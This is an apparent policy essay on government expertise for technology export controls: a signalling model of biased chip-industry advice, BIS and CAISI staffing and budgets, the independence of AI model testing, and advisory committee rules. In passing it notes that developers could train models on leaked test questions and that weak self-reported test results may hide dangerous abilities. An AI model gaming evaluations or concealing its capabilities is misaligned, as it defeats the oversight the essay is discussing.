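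Suppose an official must set a control threshold on a scale from 0, the strictest, to 1, the loosest. The right position depends on technical facts that a chip company knows and the official does not. The official considers every position equally likely to be right. The company always wants the threshold 0.05 looser than the official would choose with full knowledge, and this gap is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the threshold and the position it prefers.

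Exact figures from the company are not credible. If the right position is 0.40, the company wants 0.45, so it would report 0.45 to an official who believed it. An official who expects this will subtract 0.05, which gives the company a reason to report 0.50 instead, and so on.

Vaguer messages can be credible because the company can then exaggerate only by a large jump. With a bias of 0.05, it can send three distinct messages:

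| The company's message | Range in which the right position lies | Where the official sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "Strict" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Middling" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Loose" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The official responds to each message by choosing the middle of the range that message covers. Suppose the right position is 0.10, so the company would like a slightly looser 0.15. If the company truthfully says "strict", the official chooses 0.07, which is 0.08 away from what the company wants. If it says "middling", the official chooses 0.30, which is 0.15 away. The company is therefore better off telling the truth.

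Each cut point is the position at which the company does not care which of two neighbouring messages it sends. At 0.13 it wants 0.18, which is halfway between 0.07 and 0.30. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, derives the general rule that neighbouring ranges must differ in width by four times the bias, which here is 0.20. If the narrowest range has width *w*, the three widths add up to the whole scale:

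*w* + (*w* + 0.20) + (*w* + 0.40) = 1

This gives *w* = 0.133, so the cut points fall near 0.13 and 0.47. With four messages, the other three ranges would have to be 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 wider than the narrowest one. Those additions total 1.20, more than the whole scale, so three messages is the maximum. With a bias of 0.25, each range would have to be 1.00 wider than the one below it, which leaves no room for a second message, so the official learns nothing.

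The ranges widen towards the loose end because the company always wants to push the official in that direction. When the company says "strict", it is speaking against its own interest, so the official can interpret the message fairly precisely, whereas "loose" covers more than half the scale.

Even so, the advice is worth having. Without it, the official would choose 0.50 and have an average squared error of 0.083. The three messages reduce that to 0.016. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, that more information gets through as the two sides' interests get closer, at least in the standard cases. He adds that communication can always fail completely. If officials ignore everything an adviser says, the adviser has no reason to say anything informative, even when both want exactly the same thing.

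By the same arithmetic, if the official let the company set the threshold, the error would always be 0.05 and its square 0.0025, less than a sixth of the figure for advice. Taken literally, the example favors handing over the decision. In practice nobody can measure a company's bias that well, and with a bias of 0.30 the squared error from handing over the decision would be 0.09, worse than ignoring the company altogether.

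The example also assumes that the adviser already knows everything relevant. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to find out. An expert who will make the decision learns what serves his own choice. If he has to persuade someone else, he can have a reason to gather information that is equally useful to both, and then asking for advice works better than delegating. A chip company that set its own threshold would study its sales closely and would have much less reason to study Chinese weapons laboratories.

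### Adding an adviser with the opposite bias

Political scientists have studied this problem in legislatures, which depend on committee members who know more than their colleagues and have interests of their own. In 1989 Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel modelled a legislature that hears from two such members with opposing biases. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan considered a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. They found that consulting both is always beneficial when the experts have opposing biases, but never when they are biased in the same direction.

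If the first chip company exaggerates, a second that also wants the threshold 0.05 looser has no motive to correct it. An American AI developer that competes with Chinese firms may well want the threshold tighter, so it has good reason to point out the exaggeration. The chip company can do the same when the developer overstates the danger. Krishna and Morgan showed that an extended debate, in which the experts can rebut each other, may bring out the full truth. An official could imitate this by showing each side the other's submission and asking for a reply. A comment period doesn't give the two sides a chance to rebut each other if everybody files on the last day.

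*Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan 2001), a companion article on committees, found that a legislature free to choose any policy can get all of the members' information when their interests differ, but always loses some when their interests are alike. For technology controls, this suggests that ten exporters on a committee may add less information than one exporter and one well-informed opponent.

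Laboratory evidence supports part of this. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2018) had participants play the roles in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model. Biased committee members still improved the legislature's decisions, but they conveyed less information when their biases were more extreme. A lobbyist who would oppose any control and a hawk who would ban every chip are therefore a poor pair of advisers, even though their biases are opposed.

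The case for opposing advisers also depends on the official keeping the decision. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a principal who delegates the decision prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones.

### What the models leave out

Employees have biases too, so these results do not justify trusting them and distrusting everyone else. Officials who depend on employees face the same problem of cheap talk. Gailmard and Patty's zealots are one source of bias, and habit is another. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study in which research teams communicated less with outsiders the longer they had worked together, and they connect this with the tendency to reject ideas from elsewhere. In *A Decision-Maker's Guide to Science Advising*, which draws on American experience, Beckler (1991) warns that staff may press a decision-maker not to seek outside advice because they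 do not want their views challenged.

Crawford and Sobel's adviser also speaks only once, whereas a chip company deals with BIS for decades. Suppose the company in the example can give exact, honest advice as long as the official trusts it. By exaggerating once, it would get the threshold it wants and avoid a loss of 0.0025. If the official found out and ignored the company at the next decision, the company's expected loss on that decision would rise by about 0.083, more than thirty times as much. A 3% chance of this is enough to make honesty worthwhile. With a bias of 0.25, the chance would have to be about 75%, so future dealings are much more likely to keep a mildly biased adviser honest than a strongly biased one.

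This works only if officials eventually learn which advice was right and remember who gave it. An agency that loses staff as quickly as BIS did in 2025 and early 2026 won't know which advisers were reliable unless someone keeps a record. Specialists on staff can remember how past advice turned out, which is one of the better reasons to employ them.

Many claims can also be checked. Sobel describes what happens when people may stay silent but cannot lie. Whoever has the best news reveals it, and the audience assumes that anyone still silent has worse news. The person with the next-best news then has a reason to speak up too, and eventually everyone does. This requires both sides to agree on what counts as good news, and some way to stop people lying. The January 2026 rule on chips of the H200's class guards against lying by requiring an independent American laboratory to test samples before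 export.

Checking can show that an ability is present more easily than that it is absent, and this limit matters a great deal for technology controls. Sobel's example is a pianist, who can prove by playing that she meets a certain standard but cannot prove that she plays no better, because she might be holding back. An AI developer can likewise demonstrate that a model can do something. But a company that wants to escape a control usually has to show that its model or chip cannot do something dangerous, and a poor result in its own tests is weak evidence of that. The government therefore needs testers who will try hard to get the dangerous result.

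Advisers can also be more credible when officials ask them to compare things. Sobel reports work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh showing that an expert may be able to rank several items honestly even when nobody would believe the expert's figure for any one of them. A chip company has a reason to exaggerate how much a restriction would hurt it. If BIS asked it to rank five possible restrictions by how much each would hurt, it would gain less from exaggerating, since it could not put all five at the top. The result holds under particular conditions, including that the items are similar and independent, but asking for a ranking takes almost no effort.

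### Matching tasks to people

Beckler recommends outside advice when a question goes beyond the staff's expertise, calls for people at the cutting edge of a field, or is important enough to need an independent view. He would not ask advisers for the final answer. Scientists can estimate the chance of detecting an underground nuclear test, for example, but the decision-maker must judge how high that chance needs to be to protect the country. He considers the professional staff critical because they turn a policy problem into questions the advisers can answer, and then follow up on the advice.

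Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a similar arrangement for AI companies in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They compare employing auditors, contracting the work out, and having an employee direct outside specialists. Employees reduce the risk of leaks but raise more doubts about independence. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option, partly because the employee in charge can give different people different levels of access to secrets. They reason from auditing standards and have no results from companies that tried each option.

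Gomez and colleagues note that testing a model's abilities requires specialists who are scarce and that the findings go out of date quickly, whereas checking the security systems around a model relies mostly on ordinary IT skills. An agency could therefore borrow specialists for particular tests of a model and have its regular security staff check the surrounding systems.

The table applies these arguments to five common tasks in technology control.

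| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting control thresholds | Mixed: employees draft, and outsiders with opposing interests try to defeat the draft | Company engineers have a stake in the result, so an opponent needs the chance to correct them and an employee has to judge between the two. |
| Reviewing licences | Employed | The work is constant and involves trade secrets and intelligence. A reviewer with other clients could gain from the decision. |
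| Testing an AI model | Mixed: an employed core team, with specialists on loan or contract | A developer cannot easily prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so the government needs testers of its own. No agency can employ experts in every field that a model might affect. |
| Forecasting technical progress | Mostly outside, with a few employees to compare forecasts and record how they turned out | The knowledge is spread across many companies and laboratories and changes quickly. Most of it is not secret, and time will show which forecasters were right. |
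| Estimating costs | Mixed: employed economists use company data and commission outside studies | Companies hold the sales records and have a reason to overstate their losses. Economists can check the records, and much of the modelling is easy to specify in a contract. |

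## Hiring technical staff and protecting their independence

A government that decides to employ its own licence reviewers and model testers must settle how many it needs, where to find them, what to pay them and whose orders they follow. Two American bodies show how difficult this is. BIS has controlled dual-use exports for decades but has no long-term workforce plan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, dates from 2023 and has had no permanent director since July 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the Commerce Department. In 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

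### From tasks to posts

An advertisement for "an AI expert" may attract excellent people who lack the expertise a particular job needs. Spotting the connection-speed loophole of 2022 took experience with large training jobs, while judging a Chinese factory's output takes knowledge of chip manufacturing, and people usually build these skills in different careers. A manager can list the technical questions that decisions expected over the next two or three years will raise, then write job descriptions from that list.

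For routine work, the number of posts needed is the number of cases multiplied by the hours each takes, divided by the hours one person has available. BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023. If, to use invented figures, each took three hours of an engineer's time and an engineer had 1,500 hours a year for casework, BIS would need about 76 engineers. At six hours each, it would need about 152. Someone has to time the real work, because the estimate depends almost entirely on how long each case takes.

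BIS last made a long-term assessment of its resource needs in 2016, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The assessment was the basis for a five-year budget strategy, but BIS stopped mentioning the plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017. It could not tell GAO what had happened because the employees who had worked on the plan had left. BIS also counted its cases but not the time or staff they required. Officials said that unpredictable funding discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next annual request. That is understandable, but without data on how long licence reviews take, BIS is poorly placed to ask Congress for more reviewers.

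The Bureau of Industry and Security still grew, from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. Of the 182 extra posts, 104 went to a new office that protects American communications networks from foreign suppliers, and 76 went to enforcement. Export Administration, which reviews licences and writes the rules, gained one post, going from 217 to 218.

Licence applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, from roughly 114 to about 174 per post in Export Administration. Better software may have absorbed some of the extra work. GAO's figures count posts by office, not profession, so they do not show how many engineers each side had, but posts in the office responsible for control thresholds stayed flat while enforcement posts grew by 44%. BIS had reasons to favour enforcement, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but better enforcement could not have stopped sales of the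 A800, which were legal.

### What a team costs

The most detailed public estimate of a technical team's cost comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. In 2026 it calculated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. It took a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. That gives about $350,000 a year per technical employee, or $7 million for twenty.

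Twenty specialists also need managers, computers and outside help. IFP allows one support employee for every six to ten technical ones and adds 10% for other overheads. It then adds 10% of the new total for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. With three support staff, the team of twenty costs:

23 × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $10.4 million

That is slightly more than the $10 million Congress appropriated for all of CAISI in fiscal 2026. IFP puts the money available at about $15 million, because CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The table uses the same formula to estimate roughly how many people each of the larger budgets would support.

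| CAISI budget | Amount per year | Approximate staff, including support | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available in fiscal 2026 | $15 million | 33 | Part of the work in the limited version |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million | 57 | Basic tests of new models for the main security risks, and baseline standards |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 | Faster testing of advanced models, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of progress in the United States and abroad |
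| IFP's fully equipped version | $84 million | 185 | Every task in the plan, with more frequent tests and joint work with intelligence agencies |

The formula uses one salary for everyone. IFP acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. IFP also drew on conversations with people at organisations that evaluate AI, who are likely to think evaluation deserves more money.

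However, others have reached similar conclusions. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to establish the centre in law, said it needs close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, also urges Congress to increase the centre's funding.

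Britain already spends about as much as IFP's fully equipped version would cost. CAISI's $10 million appropriation is about an eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. In 2025 UK AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff. Its advertisements for research posts that year offered about £65,000 to £145,000, combining an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance that could be larger than the salary.

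At $1.30 to the pound, the top of that range is about $190,000, slightly less than the salary IFP assumes for a typical technical employee at CAISI. Britain has therefore built the larger team mainly by funding more positions, without needing to match American salaries. A testing centre in the United States may still have to pay more, because it competes directly with the Californian AI companies.

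IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it matched Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. The comparison is a weak argument for a larger budget because testing a model costs about the same however large the government is.

### Ways into government

Different posts need different hiring routes. Ordinary federal pay may be enough for a licence reviewer, who gains from job security and a long career. IFP argues that senior researchers and team leaders need more than the normal maximum salary. NIST can offer this through special senior scientific posts or appointments outside the usual competitive system.

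A federal agency can also borrow staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, state government or non-profit research institute can lend it an employee for up to two years, extendable to four. Other agencies can lend staff too, sometimes while continuing to pay them.

| Route | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent post at ordinary pay | Licence review, and keeping track of past cases and advice | AI companies can offer several times as much |
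| Post at special pay | Senior researchers and team leaders | The agency has few such posts, and colleagues doing similar work earn less |
| Fixed term | Skills that date quickly, such as knowledge of one generation of chips | The specialist may leave soon after learning the agency's procedures |
| Loan from a university or national laboratory | Tests that need a rare speciality, such as virology | The specialist's career depends on another employer |
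| Fellowship | Researchers who want to try government work | An outside funder may have a stake in the agency's decisions |

IFP regards staff loans as a stopgap that could not staff even its limited version of CAISI. For fellowships, it favours the EPIC Act, a bill to create a charitable foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. But an engineer should not test the models of the company that pays for her fellowship, and she might be reluctant to criticise a company that could fund her next one. The foundation could reduce this problem, though not remove it, by pooling donations and keeping donors out of choosing fellows.

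Recruits from industry can have a conflict of interest, because AI companies often pay researchers partly in shares. American criminal law bars federal employees from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests, so a recruit who keeps the shares may have to stay out of decisions about a former employer. Those could be the decisions on which the agency most needs her. It is better to settle how to handle the conflict before making the offer.

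Security clearance commonly takes several months, and the United States normally grants it only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers working there. Agencies can shorten the delay by starting the checks as soon as a candidate accepts, and they can give the new employee unclassified work in the meantime. They can also keep some specialists cleared between assignments so a laboratory can lend them at short notice.

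Reviewers with security clearances may still be unable to see the evidence. GAO found that only a limited number of staff in the Defense and Energy Departments had access to the classified website where BIS stores its reports on foreign buyers. Energy's reviewers did not always know that a report existed. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying a licence simply to start a formal dispute, because BIS shares more information at that stage. Hiring another engineer would do little to help these reviewers, who mainly need access to the website.

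### Britain's chief scientific advisers

Most British government departments have a chief scientific adviser, who advises ministers and senior officials and checks the quality of the scientific evidence the department uses. These advisers are typically senior academics or industrial scientists on fixed terms of about three years, and many work part-time and keep a university post. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, leads the network of departmental advisers.

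All three departments that play a large part in British export licensing (Business and Trade, Defence, and the Foreign Office) have such an adviser. If Business and Trade lacks a specialist in quantum sensors, its adviser can ask a counterpart at Defence who understands them.

A professor with a job to return to takes less personal risk than a career official when she tells a minister that the evidence for a policy is poor. Protecting her scientific reputation also gives her a reason not to endorse a weak case. Neither advantage is certain, because she may want a second term or a larger role, and her university may depend on research money from the companies the department regulates.

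One part-time chief scientific adviser cannot review thousands of licences or follow every field in which the department might restrict exports. Like Cohen and Levinthal's "gatekeeper", she needs colleagues who can understand her explanations. Officials may also consult her only after ministers have settled on a policy. For technology controls, she is probably most useful in helping to recruit specialists and in questioning the technical case for a new threshold before ministers approve it. The department would still need engineers to prepare that case.

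### Keeping experienced staff

BIS's workforce fell by a net 101 people, or 19%, after 2024, according to federal personnel office data in TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a 2026 Bloomberg investigation. The number who left may be higher, because the net figure also counts new hires. BIS had filled about 533 of its 585 posts at the end of fiscal 2024, so the fall left it with around 430 people, not far above the 403 posts it had in 2013.

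Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff left, including several engineers, at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licensing. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts changed hands, some more than once. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked at BIS for at least ten years, under presidents of both parties. New recruits will take years to build the same knowledge of exporters and past cases.

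The administration says BIS needed to change. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Bloomberg that the government had previously approved exports with too little scrutiny and that BIS now took a "nimble and hands-on approach". A person familiar with the bureau's operations described many of those who left as disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs. The same person told Bloomberg that the target was 100 additional staff by July 2026.

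An elected government is entitled to change licensing policy and to expect officials to carry it out. BIS received a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for hundreds of enforcement posts, and an investigator cannot easily do a semiconductor engineer's job.

Critics point to slower licensing. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a letter that the average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, 20% below its annual average for 2019 to 2023.

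The staff losses probably made the delays worse, but the published figures do not separate their effect from that of other causes. Bloomberg's sources said the number of licences processed fell by about 25% in 2025, while the person familiar with BIS's operations said applications had fallen by 15%, which would account for more than half of that drop. That person also mentioned the 43-day government shutdown, and Bloomberg found evidence of a months-long pause in licensing early in the administration.

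Senior officials' involvement may also have slowed the work. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, many of them routine, and his predecessors rarely intervened in individual cases. The person familiar with BIS's operations accepted that the administration had taken more control but denied that this caused a backlog.

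Personal review by a political appointee makes sense for a large sale of AI chips, which can affect relations with China. But applying it to nearly every case could weaken the staff over time. Gailmard and Patty's model suggests that staff reviewers have less reason to study a difficult case if an appointee may overrule them at any moment. BIS could instead reserve senior review for particular destinations, items or values.

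One dispute shows why technical staff should give important advice in writing. In autumn 2025 Kessler backed a rule extending restrictions to the subsidiaries of sanctioned companies. China responded within days by limiting exports of rare-earth magnets, and the United States soon suspended the rule as part of a trade truce. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that career staff had warned Kessler beforehand that the rule would be hard to implement. The person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this. A dated memorandum would settle whether the staff gave the warning, though Kessler could have had good reasons to go ahead despite it.

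### CAISI's directors, publications and reporting lines

CAISI's staff faced more direct questions about their independence in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him before he had finished the hiring process. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction.

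Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has since doubled as the centre's acting director, and has less time than a full-time director would to defend its staff in disputes with other parts of government.

CAISI's freedom to publish came into question in June. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean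 Cairncross as one of those officials. The officials were concerned that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was still expected to test models and share results within government.

The pause soon had exceptions. On 17 July, NIST (2026) published CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of another Chinese model, followed six days later. CAISI published a third evaluation, of GLM-5.3, on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). By early December, NIST had also listed CAISI's advice on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI. The draft is open for comment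 until 22 February 2027.

The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. But all three models that CAISI publicly evaluated after the June instruction were Chinese. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment compares that model with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" as a group, without naming them. It shows that the Chinese model was weaker at attacking a simulated company network, but not which American model was strongest.

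It is unclear how much the June instruction changed this. CAISI's public evaluations already focused on Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek, although its predecessor and UK AISI published joint tests of American models in 2024. Much of CAISI's work was probably already confidential. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026, some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov, but only a few were public.

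Reporting lines changed in the autumn. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). About a week later Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the technology news site The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

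### Secrecy and central direction

Testers have good reasons to keep some of their work secret. A full account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same, and a developer who obtained the test questions could train a model to do well on them. Companies also voluntarily lend CAISI unreleased models, often with their safeguards reduced or removed, and might stop if they expected the results to become public.

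One argument for central direction is speed. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a model that could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. IFP reports that weeks later the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. Unlike a small unit inside NIST, the White House can tell departments to share access. A White House official told The Information that the move was planned in response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

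Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or play down findings to suit the technology industry. The administration has asked AI companies to police themselves, so an alarming result about an American model could embarrass it. The critics did not point to any finding that had been altered, but if officials did alter one and kept the original secret, outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

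Some members of the administration's own party want the centre to publish. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios that CAISI's open reports helped other researchers and warned American businesses away from insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI, which would publish "to the extent possible". Publishing also helps with hiring, because many researchers build their careers on published work, and it lets outside experts find mistakes in a test.

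The arguments for secrecy mostly concern details, such as working attack methods, test questions and company secrets. They are much weaker reasons to withhold a model's overall result. CAISI's reports on Chinese models give success rates without instructions for an attack, and CAISI could report on American models in the same way. If a model is not yet on sale, CAISI could delay publication until its release, or until the developer had fixed the worst problems.

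The need for coordination justifies letting the White House choose which models the centre tests first and which agencies see the results, but it does not require political officials to approve the wording of technical findings. The centre's technical head could sign each finding, and an official who disagreed could attach a separate note. Setting the publication rules before testing began would make it harder for officials to bury results they disliked. Any exception to those rules could include a written reason and an expiry date. If a finding had to stay classified, GAO or a congressional committee with the right clearances could compare the original with what ministers and agencies received.

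Informal reporting provides none of these safeguards. It lets the White House influence the staff without a clear record of who told them to do what, and the acting director may not know about every instruction.

Congress could make the centre more durable by establishing it in law, as Obernolte's bill would do. The America First Policy Institute supports giving it formal authority, partly to protect its mission from political turnover. A statute could fix the director's term and specify who signs the findings, but it could not make a president consider them. A centre does not seem to need complete separation from ministers to publish regularly. UK AISI is part of a government department under a minister, and it put its name to the Kimi K3 assessment six weeks after officials in Washington had told CAISI to stop.

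## Choosing and running outside advisers

Outside advice can cost a government very little. BIS hears from industry about new technologies through its Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee, which has up to 50 members and a budget of $27,498 a year, according to BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what IFP estimates one technical employee at CAISI costs. BIS pays the members no fees or travel costs, and the budget covers about a third of one employee's time to organise their work.

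The committee costs the government little because someone else pays the experts, often a company that makes items BIS controls. A government that wants advisers with less at stake, or with months to spend on a problem, has to find them elsewhere.

### The main forms of advice

The speeds and costs in the table are rough, since both depend on the question.

| Form | Typical speed | Cost to the government | Access to secrets | Who picks the experts | Who pays them |
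|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing advisory committee | Weeks to months, depending on when it meets | Tens of thousands of dollars a year for BIS's | High, for members with clearance | The department | Usually their employers |
| National Academies study | A year or more | Often $1 million or more | Possible, but most studies use public evidence | The Academies | Nobody; the sponsor pays for staff and travel |
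| JASON | A few months, mostly over one summer | Several hundred thousand dollars a study | High | Existing members | The sponsoring agency |
| Federally funded research centre or national laboratory | Days for a quick question, months for a study | The full cost of staff time | High, often including companies' confidential data | The centre's managers | The sponsoring agency |
| Think tank | Weeks to months | Often nothing | Usually none | The think tank | Donors, companies and sometimes governments |
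| Public comment | Usually 30 to 60 days, plus time to read the replies | Staff time | None | Nobody | Their employers or themselves |
| EU AI Act's scientific panel | At any time, if it sees a risk | Part of the European Commission's budget | Some confidential information from AI developers | The Commission | The Commission |

The National Academies are private bodies that Congress chartered to advise the government. Beckler notes that their committee members serve unpaid and that outside experts criticise a draft report before publication. These practices make the reports unusually careful but also slow. An 18-month study could help with a question such as how export controls affect university research, but it would have come too late to help officials drafting the October 2022 chip rule.

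JASON is a group of several dozen scientists, most of them academics, that has studied problems for the defence and energy departments since 1960. Its members choose their own successors, so an official cannot fill the group with allies. In 1995 JASON advised that the United States could remain confident in its existing nuclear weapons without testing them, and President Clinton then sought a complete test ban. This independence does not protect a group's funding. The Pentagon ended its contract with JASON in 2019, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons had to fund the group instead.

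Federally funded research and development centres work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They include the Institute for Defense Analyses, several centres run by RAND and MITRE, and nearly all the Energy Department's national laboratories. Federal rules require them to avoid conflicts of interest and generally bar them from competing with companies for ordinary contracts, so companies are more willing to show them confidential data. A national laboratory could have run the same training job at two connection speeds and reported the difference to BIS. But a centre that gets most of its income from one department may hesitate to tell that department its policy has failed.

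Think tanks can study questions that no official wants to ask, as IFP did with its budget for CAISI. But they have to work mostly from public evidence, and their donors influence which subjects they can afford to study. Beckler found that unsolicited reports rarely reached decision-makers, and recommended making a staff member responsible for finding the useful ones.

Public comment reaches the widest group, including people officials would not have thought to invite, but it comes late. Officials have already chosen an approach by the time they publish a draft, and an interim final rule is in force before the first comment arrives.

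The European Union's scientific panel advises on the regulation of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, so it has no role in export licensing. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of their interests. Most American advisers wait to be asked, but this panel can act on its own initiative. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists the panel's "qualified alerts" about risks at Union level among the ways regulators can learn of a problem. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the Commission decides whether to do so.

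The officials who receive an alert from the panel need enough expertise to judge it. The Commission's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with duties that went well beyond safety. Gardhouse and colleagues put its pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI. The panel may therefore know more about a model than the officials who have to act on its warning.

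### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act demands

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it feared that industry was using committees to influence government in private. The Act applies when an agency sets up or manages a group that includes outsiders and wants the group's collective advice. Its main demands are:

- a charter that states the committee's purpose and cost, which the agency must normally renew every two years
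- members who are fairly balanced in their points of view
- public notice of each meeting, normally at least 15 days ahead
- open meetings, at which the public may submit statements
- minutes and public access to the committee's papers
- a federal officer who approves each agenda, attends each meeting and can end it

An agency can close all or part of a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, among other reasons. The Federal Register (2026) notice for the emerging-technology committee's meeting on 2 June allotted 15 minutes to the open session and up to six and a half hours to the closed one. BIS justified closing the session on the grounds that members might discuss trade secrets and that early disclosure could frustrate a planned government action. The second concern is serious because BIS invited participants to identify uncontrolled technologies that it should control,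 and a foreign buyer who heard that list could stock up before controls took effect.

Congress had exempted this committee from the Act's rules on open meetings, public records and automatic termination. BIS still followed the ordinary procedure for closing a meeting, so those 15 minutes were more than the Act required.

The requirement for balance is weaker than it sounds. The charter calls for a range of viewpoints and for expertise in fields including national security and academic research. For industry, though, the factors it names are the size of firms, their location and their products. Ten chip companies of different sizes from different states would meet that description even if all ten wanted a looser control threshold. Krishna and Morgan's work suggests that the tenth would then add little to what officials had learned from the first.

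Members from outside government also sit on the committee as representatives. Under federal ethics rules, a representative speaks for an interest, such as a company or an industry, and is not covered by the criminal law on employees' financial conflicts. A chip company's representative can therefore advise on a threshold that affects the company's chips. If an agency wants an expert's personal judgement, it can instead appoint her as a "special government employee". She must then disclose her finances and stay out of matters that affect them, unless the agency grants a waiver. Both arrangements are legitimate, but officials should treat a representative's advice as evidence from an interested party.

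The Act lets officials get outside advice in several ways without setting up an advisory committee of their own. An official can telephone five experts and ask each for a personal opinion, which is quick, but the experts can't correct one another's claims because they never hear them. Research centres working under contract are also generally outside the Act. A separate section of the Act covers the National Academies. It requires them to publish the names of proposed committee members for comment, and it bars an agency from using their advice if the agency controlled the committee.

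The Act also does not require most agencies to respond to the advice they receive. It requires a response only to public reports from presidential committees, and that response is due within a year.

### BIS's committees and its contact with industry

A version of BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* that includes the 2025 calendar listed six committees. Four covered groups of products: information systems, materials, sensors and transport equipment. The other two dealt with regulations and emerging technology. By late November 2026, BIS listed only the emerging-technology committee and a new one on deregulation and simplification, with no meetings scheduled. The new committee's page, *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)*, had "Coming soon" in place of both a description and a list of members.

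The information-systems committee, which helped BIS fix the definition of "operations" in the 2022 chip rule, is among those no longer listed. The emerging-technology committee has a broad enough remit to take over such work, since it covers every category on the control list. But under its charter, it must look five or ten years ahead, and its members would have to work on the details of existing entries in the same few meetings.

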